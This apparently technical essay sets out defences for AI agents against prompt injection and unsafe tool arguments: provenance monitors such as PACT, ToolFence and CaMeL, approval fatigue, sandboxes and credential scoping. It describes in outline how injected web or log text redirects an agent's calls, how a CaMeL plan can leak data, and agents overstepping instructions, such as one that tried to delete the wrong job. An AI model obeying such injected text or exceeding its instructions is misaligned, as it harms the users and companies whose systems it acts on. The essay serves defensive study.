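(O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)

A sentence that mixes the user's words with a web page's therefore counts as EXTERNAL, and its record lists both sources.

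Before each call, PACT checks that every argument has a high enough trust level, has no sources forbidden for that argument, and has no outstanding obligations. If any check fails, PACT blocks the whole call. At PACT's most detailed setting, a procedure that the company trusts can waive a specific failed check for a specific role. The value keeps its full history, and the exemption doesn't apply if the agent uses the value in another role.

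### A web page that may fill an email but not address it

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The email tool takes a recipient and a body. The recipient is a target, and the user typed the address, so its level is USER and it passes. The body is content, and its text comes from the web page, so its level is EXTERNAL. The contract permits that level for content, so the email goes out.

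Now suppose the page contains an instruction to send the summary to a different address, and the agent follows it. The body passes as before, but the recipient's level is now EXTERNAL, which is below USER, so PACT blocks the call however persuasive the instruction was.

Fan and colleagues use these two cases to prove that a monitor can't handle both correctly if it allows or blocks a whole call based only on whether outside text influenced it. Both calls contain outside text, so blocking such calls stops the legitimate email, and allowing them sends the summary to the attacker.

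### The same rule applied to a manifest

The operations assistant's `apply_manifest(text)` has one argument, whose role is command. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to repair the billing service, and the assistant reads the logs and writes a manifest. If a stranger's log entry influenced the text, the manifest's level is min(USER, EXTERNAL), which is EXTERNAL, so PACT blocks it. An attacker therefore can't use a log entry to get a program onto the cluster this way.

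The same rule blocks a useful repair. A genuine log entry may show that the service has run out of memory, and the assistant may try to raise the memory limit in response. PACT can treat an email's body and recipient differently, but it treats a manifest as a single value, so it can't let the log influence the memory limit without also letting it influence the image.

The template from the previous section, `deploy(service, image, replicas)`, restores the distinction. The engineer names the service, and the image digest comes from the company's approved list. The company could let logs influence how many copies run, since the template already limits the number to between 1 and 10.

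An attacker might also try to disguise where a value came from by passing it through several tools. In one test, a tool summarises text from a web page before it reaches `deploy_config`, a tool that changes settings. The summary may have the higher TOOL_OUTPUT level, but its record still lists the web page, so PACT can block it as coming from a forbidden source. Without this record of earlier steps, PACT stopped 80% of attacks in a controlled test, down from 100%.

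### How PACT performed

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on nine legitimate actions and eight attacks, with correct labels supplied in advance. PACT handled all 17 correctly. A simplified version of CaMeL, a 2025 defence, blocked every attack but also six of the nine legitimate actions. The researchers designed these scenarios around calls that mix trusted and untrusted arguments, so the test shows that the rule works as intended, but not how often it would matter in practice.

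They then ran PACT with automatic labelling on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks. The table shows results for the three models the paper describes as the strongest. Both PACT and CaMeL stopped every attack on these models.

| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks that failed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
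| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

The agents completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of their tasks with PACT than with CaMeL. The last column shows that 26, 26 and 24 of the 27 attacks failed even without PACT, so its perfect security score reflects only one to three additional attacks stopped per model. For the other two models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in the text and 100% in the table, a difference of one attack task.

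Automatic labelling is the weak point. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance in 77.4% of cases. Some mistakes only block legitimate work, but labelling an outsider's text as trusted lets an attack through. In a simulation, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks when half the roles were randomly mislabelled, but only 40% when every target was labelled "content".

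A company with a short allowlist can avoid much of this risk by writing the contracts itself. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. The trial was small, but 75 minutes is little enough time that a company could reasonably require a person to label every argument that carries code.

### ToolFence and CaMeL

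In some tasks, the target has to come from outside text. A user might ask an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill. The account number comes from a file, so PACT's default rules wouldn't allow it in the recipient field without an exemption.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) can tie an argument to a specific source. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate language model translates the user's request into a list of permitted calls. For each argument, that model can require an exact value from the request or a trusted company record, require the output of a named tool, or leave the value free. In the payment example, the recipient has to come from the bill the user named, so an account number in someone else's message fails the check. Each permission to change something also has a limited number of uses, so the agent can't make the same payment twice.

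Ordinary software compares every proposed call with this list. If a legitimate step is missing, another isolated model can review the call and add a permission for that task. This makes ToolFence more flexible than a fixed plan, but its security partly depends on that model's judgement.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but the agent completed just 43.1% of ordinary tasks. In a timed subset of runs, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without a defence, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps, and reduced the success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%.

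CaMeL restricts outside text earlier, by separating planning from reading. Li and colleagues describe a privileged model that plans the task from the user's request, a quarantined model that processes untrusted material, and a custom interpreter that tracks where each value came from. A hostile web page can therefore distort a summary but can't add a step to the plan.

This works well when the user's request determines the steps. But the operations assistant often has to read the logs before it can choose the steps, so a planner that never sees them would have to allow for every likely fault in advance.

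Fan and colleagues classify CaMeL as a defence that evaluates whole calls, but Li and colleagues point out that it labels individual values. The simplified version of CaMeL in PACT's first test may therefore have blocked legitimate actions that a well-configured CaMeL would allow.

### A trusted person can choose a harmful program

Provenance shows who chose a program but doesn't show what the program does. If an engineer copies a script from an internet forum and pastes it into a request, PACT labels it USER. A manifest that an engineer sends to the wrong cluster gets the same label. In the earlier calculation, provenance rules reduce the number of people who can choose the argument x, but anyone who still can has as much authority as before because the credentials K haven't changed.

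Code can also enter through an argument that looks like content. A contract might treat the text that a coding agent passes to `edit_file` as content and let the agent copy it from a web page, and `run_tests` would then execute it. To prevent this, the monitor would need to label the project's files as well as the agent's calls. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks that place harmful material in a permitted content field, and attacks in which the model picks a dangerous tool but gives it trusted values.

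### Reviewing the exact code that will run

When a company needs to run code that an outsider or an agent wrote, someone it trusts can read the code and accept responsibility for it. In PACT, such a review could serve as the trusted procedure that lets an action proceed after a failed check.

The approval has to apply to exact contents. When an engineer approves a manifest, the tool should record a fingerprint of its text and refuse to submit anything else under that approval. Otherwise the assistant could revise the manifest after the engineer had read it, perhaps with good intentions, and the cluster would run something nobody had reviewed.

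On GitHub, a project can list code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and require one of them to approve changes to those files. A company could make its security team the owner of workflow files, manifests and build scripts. The team should own the list too, since anyone who can edit it can remove the requirement. GitHub can also cancel approvals when someone adds new commits, so that code changed after approval needs to be approved again.

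Two-person approval requires the author and the reviewer to be different people, which protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. But if an engineer asks an agent to write a script and then approves it, the log shows two identities although only one person was involved. A company that wants two people to read the script has to require a reviewer other than the person who gave the agent its task.

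A company can store its deployment keys in a protected GitHub environment and name reviewers for it. A job then receives the keys only after one of those reviewers approves it. This is safer than relying on approval of the merge alone, because a build can run code that was never in the pull request. The reviewer still has to identify that code, and a summary may omit it, as Terraform's plans do.

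### What the 93% approval rate shows

Agents request approval far more often than colleagues do, and people may stop reading the requests. The often-cited figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives it in a single sentence with no sample size, period or method. The article is about auto mode, in which a language model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

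People can approve nearly every request and still reject the dangerous ones. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users who accept 93% might be reading every request carefully and declining some for reasons of taste. At that rate, though, the prompts rarely change what happens. Judging the reviewers requires knowing what they do with dangerous requests.

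Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

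The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so engineers running a live system may well be more careful. The low stakes wouldn't explain the decline over a session, which is the best evidence here of approval fatigue. Anthropic also chose the commands and published the results to support making auto mode the default. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

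Auto mode's design also gives up some information about provenance. The model that judges each action receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not tool results, because those may contain injected instructions. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the user hadn't named that job. But it can't determine whether an agent found a job's name in a tool's output or made it up.

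Anthropic found that users now approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but they evidently read plans more closely than individual commands. This suggests asking for fewer, more substantial approvals. The operations assistant could read logs and restart services without asking, so that an engineer could carefully review the occasional manifest that introduces new code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

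Saved approvals are also a problem. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python to run with any argument. Auto mode ignores rules that it detects are this broad.

### Pins, signatures and build attestations

After a review, the company needs to make sure the system runs the code the reviewer read. Pinning the code to its cryptographic hash does this, even if someone moves a version tag, as attackers did with tj-actions and Trivy. If nobody read the code before pinning it, the pin preserves any malicious code it contained. A pin covers only the content that was hashed, so a pinned script that downloads the latest version of another program can still run code that has changed since the review.

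A digital signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key signed the exact contents received. Unlike a pin, it lets a company accept new versions automatically, as long as they are signed with the expected supplier's key. It doesn't show that the supplier read the code, or that nobody had stolen the key.

Sigstore, an open-source project, reduces the risk of a stolen key by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that last minutes. Each certificate names an identity, such as an email address or a particular workflow in a particular repository, and a public log records its use. Anyone can obtain a certificate in their own name, so a valid signature offers little protection unless the company also checks whose it is. An attacker who can change the supplier's workflow could still sign under the supplier's identity.

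A build attestation is a signed statement of which system built a piece of software, from which version of the source, and with which settings. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines what such a statement should contain and how far to trust it. Its first build level requires only that the statement exist. The second requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. The third also requires the service to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps and to prevent builds from interfering with one another.

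Two attacks on Python packages show when checking an attestation helps and when it may not. The Ultralytics attacker uploaded two malicious versions directly with a PyPI token. A user who required an attestation from the project's own pipeline would have rejected them, because that pipeline hadn't built them. The elementary-data attacker got the project's pipeline to build and publish the malicious release. An attestation for that release could have been accurate in every detail, so to detect the attack, a user would have had to notice that the source had changed in a way no maintainer intended.

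A cluster can check an image's provenance at admission, for instance by accepting only images that the company's own build service produced from its main branch. Attestation then links the running program to the source that the code owners reviewed, but they still have to catch any harmful code during that review.

### Plugin4Shell and the pins that nobody checked

Coding agents can install plugins, which add commands and tools, from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, an exact snapshot of its code, to prevent it from changing after review. A pin has no effect unless the program that fetches the code compares what arrives with the pinned fingerprint.

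AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reported that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. The user had permitted only a reviewed plugin, but the substituted code had the user's access to files, internal systems and production environments.

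AIR, which sells security products for agent plugins, calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything when the code changes. The victim must already have the plugin installed, and the attacker must control its repository. Such control is plausible, since AIR's earlier research described repository takeovers involving 925 add-ons, which affected 134,000 agents.

The flaw has a simple fix, which Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*. After fetching the code, the agent should identify what is on the disk and stop if it doesn't match the pin. AIR points out that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the agent does the fetching. By 21 September, Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

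Even a correctly verified plugin can contain several layers of code. Red Hat (2026) describes how a plugin's instructions can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server, although the user approved only the installation. None of these components runs in a sandbox, and each has all of the user's permissions.

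## Limiting what the argument can do when it runs: restricted languages and sandboxes

Pins and reviews determine which code runs, but if a reviewer misses something, the damage depends on what that code can do. A company can limit this by accepting only programs written in a language that can't express dangerous operations. It can also run ordinary programs in a sandbox, which blocks those operations when a program attempts them.

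### Languages that leave operations out

CEL, which Kubernetes uses for admission rules, is a restricted language. According to Google's language definition, a CEL program only computes an output from its inputs and can't loop forever. It has no operation for opening a file or contacting a server, so a company can run an expression that a stranger wrote. Google's *CEL-Go Codelab* contrasts this with Python, where executing a user's code blindly is dangerous.

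The application that embeds CEL controls which data an expression receives and can add its own functions. CEL does not inspect the code behind those functions, so a developer who added one for fetching web pages would give every expression access to the network.

Other languages are restricted in different ways. The build tool Bazel uses Starlark, a reduced form of Python, and Codex uses it for its command rules, according to Li. Dhall is a language for configuration files. eBPF is a format for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Before the kernel loads an eBPF program, its verifier examines the paths the program could take and rejects any program it can't show to be safe, which includes some safe programs.

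| Language | Must programs finish? | Access to files and the network | What the host can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEL | Yes | None of its own | Data and functions that the application's developer chooses |
| Starlark | Yes, in its standard form | None of its own | Functions; some of Bazel's download files and run programs |
| Dhall | Yes | Can import text from files, web addresses and environment variables | Usually nothing; the host reads the finished result |
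| eBPF | Yes, and the verifier checks | None directly | Kernel functions, which vary with the type of program |
| CaMeL's restricted Python | It has no arbitrary `while` loops | None of its own | Every tool that the agent may use |

### Programs that finish can still do harm

Languages whose programs always finish are attractive partly because a checker can predict more about them, despite Rice's theorem. But guaranteed termination doesn't limit what a program does while it runs. An eBPF program that discards every incoming packet finishes within microseconds each time and still takes the machine offline. A Dhall file may contact a web server before it finishes. Dhall uses a separate rule to limit what a file can access, which prevents files imported from the web from reading local files or environment variables.

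WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers and servers can run. A WebAssembly module can't read a file or open a connection unless its host supplies a function for doing so. The format doesn't prevent a module from running forever, but the host can stop it after a second.

A program that is guaranteed to finish can still take a long time. Google describes CEL as evaluating in linear time, which means that doubling the input roughly doubles the work, but the full language definition qualifies this. CEL has built-in operations that apply a test to every item in a list, and these operations can be nested. If an expression nests 30 of them, each over a two-item list, the innermost test may run more than a billion times (2³⁰). Developers who embed CEL in an application can limit the nesting or disable these operations, and they are responsible for the running time of any functions they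 add.

A restricted language can make it safe to accept any program as an argument. Suppose the company lets the operations assistant supply a CEL expression that calculates how many copies of a service to run based on its current load. The company's code rounds the result to a whole number from 1 to 10 and stops any evaluation that takes too long. Whatever expression the assistant submits, the worst outcome is one copy or ten. The earlier calculation, in which accepting any program gave the assistant everything in R(K), assumed that the program could use the interpreter's credentials, which a CEL expression can't do.

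Manifests don't benefit in this way, because the image they name can contain a program in any language.

### CaMeL's interpreter

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind defence that separates planning from reading, applies a restricted language to AI agents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

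The planning model receives only the request and writes a short plan in a Python-like language. The plan fetches the email, calls a second model to extract the address, and sends the reminder. CaMeL's interpreter parses the plan into a tree and executes it one node at a time. The plan can't use any Python feature that the interpreter doesn't implement.

The interpreter also records that the address came from the email, and it checks the email tool's policy before sending the reminder. The policy might allow known addresses and require the user's approval for any other. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that take the tool, its arguments and their labels, and return a decision. The labels record where each value came from and who may read it.

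These restrictions apply to the plan but not to what the tools it calls can do. If the company connected `apply_manifest` to CaMeL, a three-line plan could start any program the cluster can fetch. The company would have to write a policy for that tool, and judging a manifest would be as hard as before.

Restricting the language makes plans easier to check in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts each plan into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. Before the agent calls any tool, a program called a model checker tests every path through those states against rules about the order of events. In one example, the agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident team's approval. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns the offending path so the planning model can repair the plan.

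CaMeLoT can also handle some rules that a gate on individual calls can't, such as Ray's example that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It can reject a plan in which some path opens an incident ticket and never closes it, but it can't guarantee that the closing tool will work when the plan runs. CaMeLoT assumes that any loop might stop or continue after each round, so it blocks some safe plans.

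CaMeL has known gaps. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a plan can leak a secret number by repeating a harmless request that many times, because anyone who can read the receiving server's log can count the requests. The leak works even though every call is permitted and the loop finishes. They suggest capping such loops or asking the user for confirmation.

Agents that work together create another gap, because one agent may copy a value from a tool's output into its instructions for a second agent, whose planning model then reads an outsider's text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents an extended interpreter that passes such values as separate variables, so the second agent's planning model never sees their contents.

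Reported task completion rates for agents using CaMeL vary widely. *ConfGuard* (2026) gives 77% on AgentDojo, and Tallam and Miller cite an older figure of 67%. Agents with CaMeL did much worse in the tests of PACT and ToolFence, but those tests used other models, some of which did poorly even with no defence, so the gap isn't all due to CaMeL. CaMeL is also slow when it has a lot of outside text to process. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails with the second model can take more than ten seconds.

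### Two language sandboxes that failed

Some products try to confine an ordinary language instead of using a smaller one. They run the untrusted script inside their own process and hide the dangerous functions from it. This is convenient, but the script and its host share memory and often objects, and one overlooked object can give the script access to the hidden functions.

vm2 is a library that lets a JavaScript application run scripts from its users. In 2022 its developers fixed CVE-2022-36067, which let a script escape and run commands on the host machine. The application's users were permitted to supply a script, and the script could obtain one of the host's own objects through the way JavaScript reports errors. Version 3.9.11 closed that route. Researchers kept finding others, and in July 2023 the maintainer discontinued the library and recommended an alternative that gives each script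 a separate instance of the JavaScript engine. Work on vm2 later resumed.

n8n, a product for automating office workflows, had a similar problem with Python. People with permission to edit a workflow could add a step containing Python code, which n8n ran in a restricted environment. CVE-2025-68668 let that code escape and run commands with all the privileges of the n8n process, which may hold the credentials for every service the company has connected. Version 2.0.0 fixed this by making a different design the default, in which a separate process runs the Python code. That is a sturdier repair than closing one route, because an escape from the language now leads only into a process that the company can confine on its own.

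### What each boundary restricts

An ordinary program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send data. Most sandboxes work by controlling those calls or changing what they can refer to.

| Boundary | What it restricts | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| System-call filter (seccomp on Linux) | Which requests a program can make to the kernel | The kernel and the list of permitted requests |
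| Landlock | Which files a program can use and, in newer versions, some network connections | The kernel and the rules |
| Container | Which files, processes and networks a program can see, and how much memory it can use | The host's kernel and the container's settings |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the host's kernel | gVisor, and the parts of the host's kernel that it uses |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Everything outside a simulated computer with its own kernel | The software that simulates the computer, the host's kernel and the processor |
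| WebAssembly | Memory outside the module, and any function the host hasn't supplied | The program that runs the module, and the supplied functions |

A system-call filter has the same weakness as the assistant's allowlist. It can permit or refuse the action "open a file", but it receives only the memory address where the file's name is stored, so it can't distinguish the canteen's menu from a password file. Landlock can, which is why developers often combine the two. According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), Codex combined them on Linux in late 2025, using Landlock to control files and seccomp to block the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now gives the default as seccomp with bubblewrap, a tool that builds a container-like view of the machine. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) describes Landlock as a lighter but less comprehensive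 fallback.

Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose all of them. gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's own kernel. A virtual machine provides stronger separation than gVisor. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation of the options it compares and the hardest to set up.

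Stronger boundaries usually reduce speed. Programs that make many system calls slow down most under gVisor, while those that mainly calculate are barely affected. Virtual machines have much less overhead than they used to, and Firecracker's developers report a start time of as little as 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead of less than 5 megabytes. A company that runs a few dozen repair jobs a night would hardly notice the delay, but it matters more to a coding agent that starts hundreds of short commands an hour.

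How well a boundary protects also depends on what its owner lets through. A container that can write to the host's files offers little protection, and code in a perfectly isolated virtual machine can still delete the customer database if it has been given the password.

### Smaller credentials for an arbitrary manifest

Suppose the company's 20 services share a namespace, and each has its own database and its own service account. Because a manifest can name any account in the namespace, `apply_manifest` gives the assistant the authority of all 20. With K₁ to K₂₀ as the accounts' credentials, the assistant can bring about at least

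R(K₁) ∪ R(K₂) ∪ … ∪ R(K₂₀)

The company now moves each service into its own namespace, and enforces Kubernetes' Restricted standard so that a pod can't take over the machine beneath it. When the billing service fails, the alarm system gives the assistant a credential that works only in the billing namespace and expires after 15 minutes. The assistant's authority during the incident is then about

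R(K_billing)

The manifest can now reach one database instead of 20, and a hostile log entry in the canteen's menu service can't lead to a change in billing. The manifest is still as arbitrary as before, and nobody has inspected it more closely.

This works only if something other than the assistant chooses the credential. If the assistant can request one for any service at any time, then over the whole night it has the combined authority of all the credentials, as it did originally. The alarm system can safely choose the credential if a stranger can't trigger an alarm for a service that is working properly.

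The assistant's credential for submitting manifests expires after 15 minutes, but a program it starts in the fourteenth minute can keep running with access after that. The program runs under the billing service's own account, and Kubernetes keeps renewing that account's token. The company therefore has to narrow the service account's permissions as well. If billing needs to read and add invoices but never delete them, its database account shouldn't allow deletion. This shrinks R(K_billing) again, whether the program is malicious or just has a bug.

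Pipelines can use the same approach. A company can run outsiders' tests on a machine that has no secrets, discard that machine after each job, and keep the publishing keys on a different machine that never runs unreviewed code. The two machines mustn't share anything that the first can change and the second will run, such as the cache in the Ultralytics attack.

### Where a program may connect

A program that can read a secret can't send it away if it has no network connection. Cutting off the network completely is often impractical because builds need to download packages, so the usual compromise is to allow connections only to a list of permitted hosts.

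That list is another allowlist, and each permitted host accepts arguments too. If a build is allowed to contact GitHub to fetch code, it may also be able to upload text to somebody else's repository there. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code checks the name of the host but, by default, doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. A company can reduce the risk by keeping an internal copy of the packages its builds need, so that it can leave GitHub off the list.

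The owner of a host name decides which machine it leads to, so the name, like an image tag, can change meaning after someone has approved it. The owner could point a permitted name at a machine inside the company's network. Claude Code's sandbox refuses a connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain special addresses, including the one from which programs on a cloud machine can obtain credentials. It allows names that lead to ordinary private addresses, since companies have internal services with such names. Codex blocks private addresses too, unless the user makes an exception. OpenAI describes its check as a best effort, because the address behind the name could change between the check and the connection. Ruling this out would require pinning the address, as a digest pins an image.

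### Keys that stay outside

Credentials are safest when they are kept out of the sandbox. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or a model that finds a creative way to expose them.

Agent-written code can read the key in its own environment, so OpenAI limits that key to connecting the environment to its service and tells developers to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use secrets and the network to install what the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent normally has no internet access.

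Some work needs a credential throughout, for example to fetch code from a private repository. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside it. On a developer's machine, Claude Code can give commands a meaningless placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key in requests to approved hosts.

A program inside the sandbox then can't steal the key, but it can still use it, because the proxy attaches the real key to any request the program sends to an approved host. This makes the proxy a potential confused deputy. For example, a hostile test script can delete repositories if the key allows it. Hiding a key therefore works best when the key's permissions are also restricted.

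### What coding agents leave outside the sandbox

Claude Code and Codex both use the operating system's sandboxing tools, but their defaults differ. Codex sandboxes the commands it runs by default, letting them change files only in the current project and blocking network access. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. Commands can then write only to the project and a temporary folder, and they need approval to connect to each new host. They can still read nearly everything on the computer, including files that contain keys, unless the user blocks those files.

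Anthropic explains that the limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so they cover whatever code `run_tests` starts, even if that code has changed since the developer approved the command.

Much of Claude Code runs outside the command sandbox. Its tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. Hooks and tool servers on the developer's machine run with the user's full access, even though a project's settings can define both. To confine these as well, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that applies the same limits to a whole process. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work.

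According to OpenAI, remote tool servers connect from OpenAI's service rather than the customer's environment, so that environment's network rules presumably don't apply to them. On a developer's machine, Codex always asks for approval before a connected tool does something destructive, provided the tool describes itself as destructive. This is a reasonable safeguard for tools that are labelled accurately, but a much weaker one if a tool's author has left out the label.

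A sandboxed agent can write files that later cause code to run outside the sandbox. The agent usually has to write to the project folder, and the developer's other programs may load settings or scripts from there unconfined. Both products therefore block changes to particular files, such as their own settings and the parts of a Git repository that can start programs. On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list of protected files only at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository the agent creates afterwards. Anthropic recommends reviewing everything the session could write to. Even after such a review, the application code the agent wrote will run unconfined when the developer starts it.

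By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, which can leave users with less protection than they expect. A company that treats the sandbox as a security requirement needs to change that setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. Soldani argues more generally that a policy the organisation manages centrally is the only layer an individual user can't switch off.

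### Approval shouldn't switch off confinement

Whoever approves a command judges its text before it runs, and a sandbox limits what the command can do if that judgement was wrong. A product that removes the sandbox from approved commands loses this protection if the approval was a mistake, as Li found with Codex's allow rules.

In Claude Code, a saved rule that allows a command can also let it run outside the sandbox. If the command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, and the rule approves this second attempt without a prompt. Users can turn off these retries, but until version 2.1.285 a project's settings could turn them back on, so a file in somebody else's repository could weaken the sandbox. Since that version, the user's decision to turn retries off takes priority.

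The best argument for exceptions is that some programs don't work in a sandbox. OpenAI recommends rules that let particular commands run outside it, and argues that this is often better than expanding access for everything. That is persuasive when a command's effects are fixed, but less so when it acts on files the agent can edit, because the agent then decides what the exception covers. Anthropic warns that if an entry in its own list of excluded commands covers an interpreter or a script in the project, Claude can write the file and then run it with the user's full access.

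Often the user can make a smaller exception, adding the one folder or host a tool needs and leaving the rest of the sandbox in place. Claude Code's auto mode does this for network access. Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the model that reviews actions considers them together with the command. Approval widens the sandbox's boundary to include those hosts, but only for that command and only while it runs.

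### A deployment has to change something

A sandbox that blocked every lasting effect would make `apply_manifest` useless. Tallam and Miller make a similar objection, that operating-system sandboxes don't address the misuse of permitted functions. For instance, if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

The objection is correct, but it applies to some actions much more than others. A test run has to produce only a result and perhaps a log, so a company can run it without credentials or network access, on a disposable disk, with very little loss. A calculation in CEL needs even less access. Deploying a new version of the billing software has to change how the company charges customers, and any boundary that permits a correct change will also permit some incorrect ones.

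For these actions, the company can limit both what the assistant can reach and what the argument can contain. The credential confines the assistant to billing, and a template can allow only approved images. In some fields, software can also check whether a requested value is plausible. *ConfGuard* does this for agents that maintain industrial equipment by comparing each value with a calibrated physical model of the machine. It can reject an impossible setting even when a trusted person supplied it, but it would accept a harmful setting that is physically plausible.

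The company can also make the remaining effects easier to reverse. It can release a new version to one of billing's ten copies and wait before changing the others. This catches many unintentional mistakes, but a malicious program could avoid doing anything harmful until the wait is over. The company can also keep backups under credentials that no manifest in the billing namespace can use. The backups would restore deleted invoices, but they couldn't undo the disclosure of a customer list that the program had already sent to a permitted host.
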